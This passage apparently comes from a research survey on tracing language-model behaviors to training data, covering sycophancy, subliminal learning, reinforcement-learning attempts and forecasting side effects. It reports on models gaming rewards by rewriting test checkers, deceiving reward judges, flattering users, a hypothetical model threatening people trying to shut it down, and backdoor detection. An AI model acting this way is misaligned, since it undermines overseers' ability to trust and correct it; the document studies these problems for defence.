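| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, 40% to 70% of the total, the answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference was also reasonable, since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where a good answer pushes back, it was +3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but +23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure toward sycophancy is weak overall and concentrated in particular kinds of data.

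These measurements describe labels, not the models trained on them, and labels can be a poor guide to how a trained model behaves. In Olmo 3's preference data, the chosen answers were slightly less agreeable than the rejected ones, yet training on them more than doubled the rate of giving way. A small average preference could also have a large effect if training amplifies it. This study doesn't conflict with the Olmo 3 results, because two models wrote Olmo 3's delta pairs without human judgment. Those pairs could make a student model sycophantic even if human preferences were nearly neutral.

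In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had information that outsiders lack. But the update combined several changes, and the published account doesn't include an experiment that separates their effects. If the explanation is right, a scoring rule applied to the model's own answers was responsible for the sycophancy, and that rule wouldn't appear in any list of training documents.

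Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for well-meant values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to reward agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasizing the values rather than suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. This shows that a reward can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it, though the researchers chose values that seemed likely to have this effect.

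Sycophancy also depends partly on the prompt. Across 14 trained models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Each model's training data was the same with and without the profile, so the data alone can't explain the increase.

### Filtering out an assistant's habits

Other behaviors besides sycophancy also survive filtering. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors that Olmo 3 shows after SFT. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal on political questions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

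Repeating the full SFT stage many times would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained the pre-SFT 7B model on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. For each habit, they ranked the examples with a probe, a language-model judge, activation similarity and EK-FAC, the influence-function method. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, trained again, and compared the result with the result of removing the same number of examples at random.

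Removing the top-ranked documents clearly affected only refusal. For most of the other habits, no method did better than removing documents at random. About 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with words like "feeling" or "concern", so the top 10% could have included all of them, but removing it did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

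To check that the methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed half of the mixture.

| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Bad documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
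| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find data that causes a behavior when the data is recognizably bad. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, even though it found more of the bad documents than activation similarity did. Either it missed the most harmful ones, or the difference is partly random variation between runs.

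This control was an easier test than the main experiment because it removed half of the data, exactly the share that was bad, instead of 10% or 25%. If 40% of ordinary SFT documents encourage a habit, removing 25% would leave many of them, however accurate the ranking. The main result therefore shows that these habits don't depend on a small set of documents that the methods can find, but it leaves open whether more filtering would work. For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee kept removing data in the judge's order, and the habit declined no faster than with random removal.

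### Taught or elicited

A dataset teaches a behavior if the model learns it from the data, and elicits a behavior if the model was already capable of it and training only makes it more frequent. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven habits were elicited. On this view, the model already had something like an assistant character before SFT, and almost any training on helpful answers brings out the whole character, including habits that those answers don't show.

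They trained the model only on programming problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean, which programming problems can hardly demonstrate. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when they added back the documents that their methods had linked to it. The evidence that these documents cause refusal is therefore that removing them reduced it and adding them back produced it.

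The model from before SFT often strays from the task, and only 14.5% of its replies counted as usable answers from an assistant. But it also shows some of the habits when its reasoning is started with "Okay" or when only the usable answers are counted. Rosser and Lee found that either change brought it closer to the trained model on every habit, and on some the difference disappeared. A clear gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

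Olmo 3's developers included instruction data from Tülu 3 in midtraining and later reused it for SFT. Finally, Rosser and Lee started from the model before midtraining, and needed four times as much training to get a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as one would expect if the model had more left to learn from SFT.

The paper partly acknowledges the limits of this explanation. Its tests suggest that training taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering mostly failed to remove the behavior, so a taught behavior can't always be filtered out. A weak push from every document would also explain many of the results, including those from training on programming problems alone. Only 49% of replies from the model in the small training run were usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model, so some of the measured habits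 may just reflect whether the model acted as an assistant at all. One filter seemed to remove references to ethical theories, but the resulting model scored like an untrained one on every other habit too.

If SFT elicited the liberal lean, something in pretraining or midtraining presumably taught it. Finding that source would require removing data from those stages, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

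### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can even acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of random numbers.
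3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the prompt, on the remaining sequences.

The student often goes on to name the owl as its favorite animal. No training example mentions owls, so a search for similar text would find nothing.

Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters, θ₀. Suppose the teacher has moved a short way, to θ₀ + δ, and thereby acquired a trait. The student now trains to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. With squared error, one gradient step of size η moves the student by

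Δ = ηJᵀJδ, so δ·Δ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher acquired the trait by a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too. This holds for any inputs, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for them, in which case Jδ is zero and the trait doesn't pass to the student.

A linear model with two weights shows how the same training example can strengthen a trait in one student and weaken it in another that starts from different weights. Let the trait be a high output on (1, 0). The teacher starts at w = (0, 0) and moves to (1, 0), so its output on an unrelated input, (1, 1), is 1. A student that also starts at (0, 0) outputs 0 on (1, 1). One training step toward the teacher's output, with η = 0.1, moves the student to (0.1, 0.1) and raises its output on (1, 0) from 0 to 0.1. If training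 continues until it matches the teacher on (1, 1), it acquires half of the trait. A student that starts at (0, 5) outputs 5 on (1, 1), which is too high, so a step with the same η moves it to (−0.4, 4.6) and lowers its output on (1, 0) from 0 to −0.4.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the argument covers only the student's first step and doesn't guarantee that later steps go in the same direction. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked the later steps in a small network. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three of the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits. It still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

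The student's gradient pointed slightly toward better digit classification in 78% of the steps. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. The student's digit accuracy therefore came from this small component, repeated over the whole run. Gradient-based attribution would not have singled out any one example.

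Later experiments show that a shared start makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students with 160 million parameters on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal. A student passed their test if it preferred the animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

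Some of the signal is in properties of the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer for these small models and 5% to 36% for 1-billion-parameter models from a different family. Frequencies are a property of the whole dataset, so it makes little sense to ask which sequence was responsible for the part of the trait they transmit.

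Whether a student picks up a trait also depends on how it is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at medium LoRA ranks (the rank sets the size of the trained addition) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues dispute the finding about medium ranks. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. But subliminal learning is not only an artifact of LoRA, because full fine-tuning can also pass on a trait if there is much more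 data, as Tang and colleagues observed in their small models.

The measured effect of training data also depends on the context of the test. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt. Someone who tested the student only without the prompt could have concluded that the number sequences had almost no effect.

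### Weak signals that add up

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account, which also applies to ordinary preference data. It starts from the observation that the log-probabilities of language models have an approximately linear structure. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt x and an answer y, one can write

log π(y | x, s) ≈ ψ(s)·φ(x, y),

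where the vector ψ depends only on the system prompt and φ only on the user's prompt and the answer. A system prompt then acts like a direction in a space that all prompts and answers share.

This suggests a way to score a preference pair. One measures how much the system prompt shifts the model toward the chosen answer:

w = [log π(y⁺|x, s) − log π(y⁻|x, s)] − [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)].

Under the linear approximation, w = [ψ(s) − ψ(∅)]·[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)], where ∅ means no system prompt. DPO pushes the model along the differences φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). If many pairs have a positive w, these differences add up to a push toward ψ(s), and the trained model should behave as if it had been given the system prompt, even if no pair is visibly connected to that prompt. The method, logit-linear selection, trains a model on the pairs with the highest w.

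A signal can be strong in a dataset but undetectable in any single example. Suppose each pair pushes the model toward a trait by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one pair is then almost as likely to push away from the trait as toward it (49.6% against 50.4%). For 100 pairs, the total push averages 1, with a standard deviation of 10, so the model may move in either direction. For 75,000 pairs, it averages 750, with a standard deviation of about 274, so the model almost certainly moves toward the trait.

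*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment from Tulu 2.5, an existing preference dataset, raised the trait in several student models compared with training on random pairs from the same data. Unlike most subliminal learning from numbers, this effect doesn't depend much on a shared initialization.

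Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect on Tulu 2.5 but not on Olmo 3's delta pairs. They scored the pairs using a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, then trained one student on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs and another on 25,000 random ones. With Olmo 3's original training settings, the two students were equally sycophantic. With the settings from the original work on the method, the selected pairs raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 points. Removing the selected pairs from the delta data didn't reduce sycophancy either. This is probably because the same two models wrote every delta pair, so a random sample already leans toward sycophancy about as much as a selected one.

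The system prompt matters too. The prompt about yielding to pressure raised the model's rate of giving way from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. A prompt telling the model to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. A search based on the word "sycophantic" might therefore target the causes of a behavior other than yielding to pressure.

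Lecture notes from MIT on this theory interpret subliminal effects as eliciting or amplifying tendencies that a model already has. That would give the number sequences, the delta pairs and the habits of Olmo 3 the same explanation. The data would select among behaviors that pretraining made available, and many different datasets could select the same one. The digit experiment fits this less easily, because the student started from random parameters and had no ability to classify digits. Its training on noise must have taught it something new.

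## Examples the model generates during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, making those with high rewards more likely. The updated model then generates the next attempts, so these examples don't all exist before training starts, as web documents, preference pairs and number sequences do. Deleting an early attempt would change which later ones exist, so its removal effect is undefined until we specify how to handle the later attempts.

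Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same prompt. In its basic form, attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s,

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A training step moves the parameters in the direction Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x), which makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four attempts earn 8, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Without the first attempt, the other three would have equal rewards and advantages of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Even within one step, an attempt's effect depends on the attempts it competes with.

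### Two ways to remove an attempt

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replay from intervention. Both cancel what the model learned from one attempt. Replay then trains the altered model on the later attempts as they were originally recorded, while intervention discards those attempts and lets the altered model write new ones. The two methods agree on average if the later data doesn't depend on the model.

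Suppose a coding model can't solve a task honestly but can cheat by rewriting the tests. At first, it cheats with probability 0.1. Each cheat earns a reward and raises this probability by 0.4, while honest attempts fail and leave it unchanged. The model makes two attempts, cheats both times, and ends with a 0.9 probability of cheating.

| Second attempt | Final probability with the first attempt | Without it | Effect |
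|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a cheat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Written anew | 0.7 on average | 0.14 on average | 0.56 |

On the fixed log, each cheat has an effect of 0.4. If training continues freely, the first cheat has an effect of 0.56, because it also raises the chance of a second cheat by 0.4. A second cheat adds 0.4, so the extra effect is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Rege proves that the same split holds generally for small changes in an attempt's weight:

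influence with new attempts = average influence on fixed logs + Σ Q̇(c) F(c).

The sum covers every possible sequence c of later attempts. Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as the attempt gains weight, and F(c) is the behavior measure after training on c.

An example's effect on a fixed log and its effect when the learner generates later examples anew can have opposite signs. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses between two actions and takes a larger step after a rewarded action that it rarely chose. Suppose it cheats with probability 1/4, a first cheat raises this to 1/2, and the second attempt earns a reward whether or not it is a cheat. With a large second step (1.5 in the proof's units), a second cheat raises the probability to 0.95, or to 0.99 if the first cheat is deleted from the log. Averaged over the possible second attempts, the first cheat changes the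 final probability of cheating by −0.02 when the log is fixed. If the learner makes its second attempt anew, the change is +0.22, because without the first cheat it would be less likely to cheat on the second attempt.

For this kind of learner, the gap shrinks faster than the effects do as the steps get smaller, provided that no action is nearly certain or nearly impossible. A rare exploit would violate that condition.

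In general, one can't tell from a log how a changed model would have altered the later data. But if the model affects that data only through the known probabilities of its own answers, one can reweight the logged attempts by how likely the changed model would have been to write them. This condition roughly holds for training on fixed prompts with an automatic checker. The weights multiply over thousands of attempts, though, so the estimate would probably be too noisy to use.

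Replaying a log can also damage a model even when nothing is removed. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its logged attempts, in the same order and with the same rewards. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell to nearly zero by step 100. Subtracting the mean reward does not change the average update in ordinary training, but once small numerical differences separate the replayed model from the one that generated the attempts, it pushes the two further apart. Correcting for the mismatch delayed the sharp drop until about step 600. Replaying a log without one attempt could therefore ruin the model whatever that attempt contained, so a fair test needs a second replay with nothing removed for comparison.

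Sheng and colleagues had more success when they trained the starting model to imitate the attempts, both right and wrong. Imitating only the last of 1,000 batches brought it within one percentage point of the original run's final performance on three benchmarks, although a smaller model needed the last 50 batches. The earlier attempts still contributed to this result, even though the starting model didn't imitate them, because they had trained the model that generated the last batch. Without them, that batch would have contained different answers.

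### Scores within the latest batch

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of later attempts by scoring each attempt only within its own round of training. The score is TracIn summed over that round's updates, but it replaces the example's loss with the objective that training raises, and the query's loss with a measure of behavior, f. For explaining a single action, f is that action's log-probability, while for explaining overall success it is the average log-probability of the batch's own actions, each weighted by its advantage.

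The scores can improve training. When Hu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, they discarded the attempts with negative scores, about half of each batch, and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. In game and robot tasks, discarding records at random rather than by score did worse than using all of them. In one game, the most harmful records often had a wrong advantage estimate, such as a bad move that training treated as a good one.

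But a score that helps filter examples for the next update may not explain the finished model's behavior. In the cheating example, such a score would miss the extra 0.16 that the first cheat contributed by making the second more likely. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, tried to estimate the longer-term effect of removing a record. They defined this effect with later attempts generated again after the removal. They split their estimate into an optimization effect, which passes through later updates, and a sampling effect, which passes through the new data. They tested it on two simulated robots by removing sets of records, retraining over two rounds with new data, and computing the linear datamodeling score.

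| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling effect added almost nothing, but it had only two rounds to build up. Liu and colleagues caution that it may not be small in other settings. It seems most likely to matter when a behavior is rare at first and quickly becomes common, which is also when people most want to know where the behavior came from.

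### A planted behavior with a known cause

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether gradient methods can identify which attempts taught a language model a behavior. The paper introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for such tests. Nautiyal first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ten examples linking two nonsense words, "frobnitz" and "QZXBT", then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the attempts, chosen at random, earned a bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". At the end of training, the model used "QZXBT" in its replies to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz", in three runs that differed only in their seed.

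Retraining without the attempts that had earned the bonus lowered the measure by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing as many other attempts at random changed nothing. With 20 test prompts, those drops are seven, three and six replies. They come from an earlier setup, in which the bonus stayed on throughout training. Nautiyal doesn't say whether the retrained models wrote new attempts, so it is unclear which of the two removal effects these numbers measure. Still, the contrast with random removal is good evidence that the attempts with the bonus mattered.

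The attribution methods mostly failed to find those attempts. In the first test, all the attempts in a training step shared one gradient, and Nautiyal measured the fraction of top-ranked attempts that had earned the bonus. The best method aimed at the behavior scored 0.40, 0.39 and 0.42 in the three runs. Ranking by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behavior, scored 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39. Chance was about 0.09. Gradient size works so well because, under the GRPO formula, a group with equal rewards produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, so a nonzero gradient often marked a step with a bonus in it. Among the early steps that had a gradient, every method was close to chance.

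Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each attempt and checked whether the scores ranked attempts containing "QZXBT" above others from the same group. The probability the model assigned to an attempt's text predicted which attempts contained "QZXBT" at least as well as the gradient methods did. The table gives the AUC after correcting for this probability, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
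|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The results from seed 0 alone suggest that size matters and direction doesn't, while those from seed 1 suggest the reverse. Even with the same model from seed 1, a new set of attempts lowered the score for direction to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. Nautiyal had to generate new attempts for this test because the logs didn't include the text of the original ones. The model had never trained on these new attempts, so the test shows whether a score can detect the behavior, not whether it can find the attempts that taught the model that behavior.

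In all three runs, the gradient of the individual "QZXBT" tokens had a positive cosine (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target built from the same word where it occurred in the model's replies. With a target that put the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. In a whole attempt, the gradients of the many ordinary tokens seem to outweigh this signal, so scoring short passages may work better. But a text search would also find the word, and it is unclear whether the signal exists for behaviors without a telltale word, such as sycophancy.

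This small study by one independent researcher used one model, one training algorithm and one planted word, so it can't show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally. The comparison with gradient size is still worth copying, since it takes almost no extra work and would have shown that most of the apparent success here was spurious.

### The attempt, the reward and the earlier data

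Only a random subset of the attempts with the planted word could earn the bonus, so two attempts with the same text could push the model in opposite directions if only one earned it. The effect of removing an attempt therefore depends on its reward as well as its text. Similarly, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in Olmo 3's preference pairs reversed their effect.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' excessive mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward used in training. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of those mentions. In 76.2% of datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for attempts that used the creature words than for attempts at the same task that didn't. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward didn't apply, and many appeared in the fine-tuning data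 for a later model.

Comparing attempts at the same task is a good way to find a suspect reward because it holds the subject constant, but it doesn't measure how much the reward contributed to the behavior. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data at the same time, so any later decline in the model's use of those words can't be attributed to either change alone.

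Data from before reinforcement learning can matter just as much. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the program that checks the answers. The models could cheat by rewriting the program, which is an example of reward hacking, or earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models still hardly ever cheated after fine-tuning, but several learned to during reinforcement learning. One with 7 billion parameters eventually cheated more than 96% of the time.

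Part of this difference could come from the honest solutions, which also changed the models. A second experiment controlled for this better by using 2,000 fine-tuning examples in every case. Models began cheating later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. For the models that needed both stages, removing either stage would have prevented most of the cheating, so the attempts that earned the reward were not solely responsible for it.

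The same attempts with the same rewards can also affect two models differently. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one trained on 5 billion more tokens than the other. They had each checkpoint answer arithmetic problems, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over 16 runs, in percentage points.

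| Source of the attempts | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Since the rewards carried no information about which answers were right, the differences must come from the attempts and from what each checkpoint had already learned. However, the averages are fragile, since one run that rose from 13.5% to 80% accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average. The design is more useful than the exact numbers because it varies the attempts and the learner separately, and one could vary the reward the same way.

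### Tracing reward hacking and deception

How much a single attempt matters depends on how rare the behavior is. If a model cheats with probability 0.1 and makes 64 attempts at a prompt, the chance of at least one cheat is 99.9%. Deleting the first cheat would change very little, because the model would soon produce others. If the probability is 0.001, the chance is only 6%, and a single cheat might lead the model to learn a behavior that it would otherwise have learned much later or not at all.

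In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with a loophole. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which the model cheats in at least half of its attempts. A model that cheated more before training didn't always reach this point sooner. The onset also varied with the order of the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the learning rate, and between repeated runs with identical settings.

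Unlike attempts, prompts exist before training, so a developer can remove or reorder them in advance. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would start cheating under settings not included in those runs. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with the new settings. They also used the simulator to flag risky prompts and choose safer orders, and these changes delayed cheating in real training runs. These results answer the question about continued training only for prompts, not individual attempts, and only for cheating that a detector can recognize.

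If a false answer fools the judge that assigns the reward, it receives the same score as a true one, so searching the log for suspicious rewards would not reveal it. Rescoring the logged attempts with a better judge could uncover lies that earned a reward. To test whether those rewards taught the model to deceive, one would have to return to a checkpoint from before the deception appeared, correct the reward, and let the model write new attempts.

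## Which notion each alignment use needs

A developer who wants to delete bad data, an auditor who wants to explain a lie and a regulator who wants to assign blame may all ask which training examples were responsible, but they need different answers. Matlin and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining. Evidence that a document contributed to an ability doesn't show that more documents like it would help the next model. A change to the data may also work even though the reason for making it was wrong.

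### Removing a behavior by filtering

Anyone who plans to delete a set of examples needs the group removal effect of that set. Individual removal effects and summed gradient or similarity scores can't substitute for it. Self-influence mostly picks out odd texts unrelated to the behavior.

The developer also needs to know what else the deletion would change. Matlin and colleagues describe a toxicity study by Coalson and colleagues in which dropping the top-ranked half of the documents cut toxicity by 33%. The deletion also made the model 21% worse at predicting text in general and 13% worse on a word-prediction test.

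Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar trade-off. Anthropic had found that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 didn't repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but it did less well because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than retraining Opus 4.7 without that training would be.

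### Finding a bad batch

To find a corrupted batch of data, one only needs a ranking that puts the batch's examples near the top, whatever the scores mean. Ranking examples by the exact effect of removing each one could even work badly, since the rest of a large batch would produce much the same behavior without it.

The usual summary statistics can also mislead. In a backdoor test by Li and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, one gradient method's ranking had an AUC of only 0.52 over all the examples, barely above chance. Yet planted examples made up 75% of the top 5%, so anyone who read the top of the list would have noticed the problem. The ranking was still a poor guide to what to delete, because planted examples made up only 46% of the top 10%. Once a few bad examples are found, a shared feature, such as a source or trigger phrase, may be a better way to find the rest. Removing them all and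 retraining then shows whether they caused the behavior.

### Explaining one reply

If a deployed model told a user a particular lie, the relevant quantity is the removal effect within that model's own training run, not the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom's method estimates this effect, and retraining with the same seed and data order can confirm the estimate. Most models choose their words partly at random, so it is better to measure the probability of the lie than to check whether it reappears in a single attempt.

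This explanation also needs a memorization check. If the model seems to have copied the lie, the next step is to look for the source and its near-copies. If it gives paraphrases of the lie about the same probability as the original wording, searching for the exact sentence will probably miss the cause. Outsiders can do some of this if they can see the model's probabilities, but they can't measure the single-run effect without the data, the seed and the training code.

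### Recitation or disposition

To tell whether a model recited an alarming sentence or is disposed to act as the sentence describes, we need both a memorization test and a measurement of how removing training examples changes its replies to varied queries. Testing only the original prompt can't distinguish the two, because the model would give the same reply in either case.

It helps to measure how often a model makes threats separately from how often it uses particular wording. Suppose a model threatens people in 20% of tests where they try to shut it down, and three-quarters of those threats use a line from a film script. After retraining without the script and its near-copies, the line disappears. If the model still makes threats in 20% of the tests, the script supplied only the wording. If the rate falls to 5%, the script also accounted for most of the threats. Finding out whether the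 remaining 5% reflects a disposition would require tests that look nothing like the film.

### Warning before training

A warning about a dataset has to predict what training on it will do, and it can be useful even if nobody knows which examples are responsible. Removal effects come too late for such a warning, because measuring them requires training the model first.

Goodfire offers such a method. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, it can predict which behaviors DPO will amplify, trace them to the data responsible and help prevent them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe how it works:

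1. They run both answers in each preference pair through the SFT model and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active.
2. They group features that tend to occur together. They also group pairs whose answers contain similar features, ignoring which answer was the chosen one.
3. For each group of pairs and each group of features, they calculate Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it), where u measures how much more often the features appear in the chosen answer than in the rejected one.

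A large positive Δ suggests that DPO will strengthen those features in that context. Subtracting the average outside the group removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer than rejected ones. Another version of the method groups the pairs by their prompts instead.

Bhalla and colleagues tested both versions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, and comparing the model's answers before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9), and 58% with pairs grouped by prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts behavior in unfamiliar situations.

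It did find problems that few people would have thought to test for. Some pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests framed as fiction, and others rewarded praise for users with nonsensical ideas about physics. One group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. DPO made all these behaviors more common.

Predicting a behavior was easier than preventing it. To restore refusals of harmful requests, the researchers subtracted a multiple of a concept's score from the reward, which worked fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried to reduce four narrower behaviors, including the physics flattery and the fan fiction. All four declined on average, but the decline was statistically significant only for made-up links to sensitive resources. After they filtered out the fan fiction pairs, DPO still made the model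 somewhat more inclined to write such stories, so the pairs were a good warning sign but not the whole cause. The researchers suspect that a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data was partly to blame.

The method might also miss the largest known side effect of this dataset. Blank and colleagues found that the data made Olmo 3 give way to challenges more than twice as often, while Goodfire found no overall rise in sycophancy after DPO on the same data. The models and tests were different, so the results don't conflict. The chosen answers in Dolci are slightly less agreeable than the rejected ones, so a method that compares their content might predict less sycophancy.

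Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find 6,575 such hard cases, each a dataset of about 150 examples that looks ordinary but changes a model's behavior in ways that readers don't expect. On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86%, where guessing would give 50%.

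Other tests have been harder for language models. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given fault, such as deception. Frontier models did little better than chance when simply asked. The best forecaster combined four signals:

- how often the fault had appeared in other fine-tuned models;
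- how consistently the dataset pushed toward it;
- how strongly the dataset pushed toward any fault;
- how often the model already showed the fault.

On new datasets and on models stronger than those used to build it, this forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80 and an accuracy of about 70% on a balanced test. In the original test set, only about 22% of cases showed an increase. If the forecaster were right in 70% of the cases with an increase and 70% of those without, about 60% of its warnings would be false alarms. That rate may be acceptable if a warning only leads to a small trial run, but not if it leads to discarding the data.

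Even a correct warning may be wrong about the size of the effect. In one test, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that a hidden behavior would appear 23% of the time, but it appeared 63% of the time after fine-tuning. Searches for keywords and related meanings had predicted no effect.

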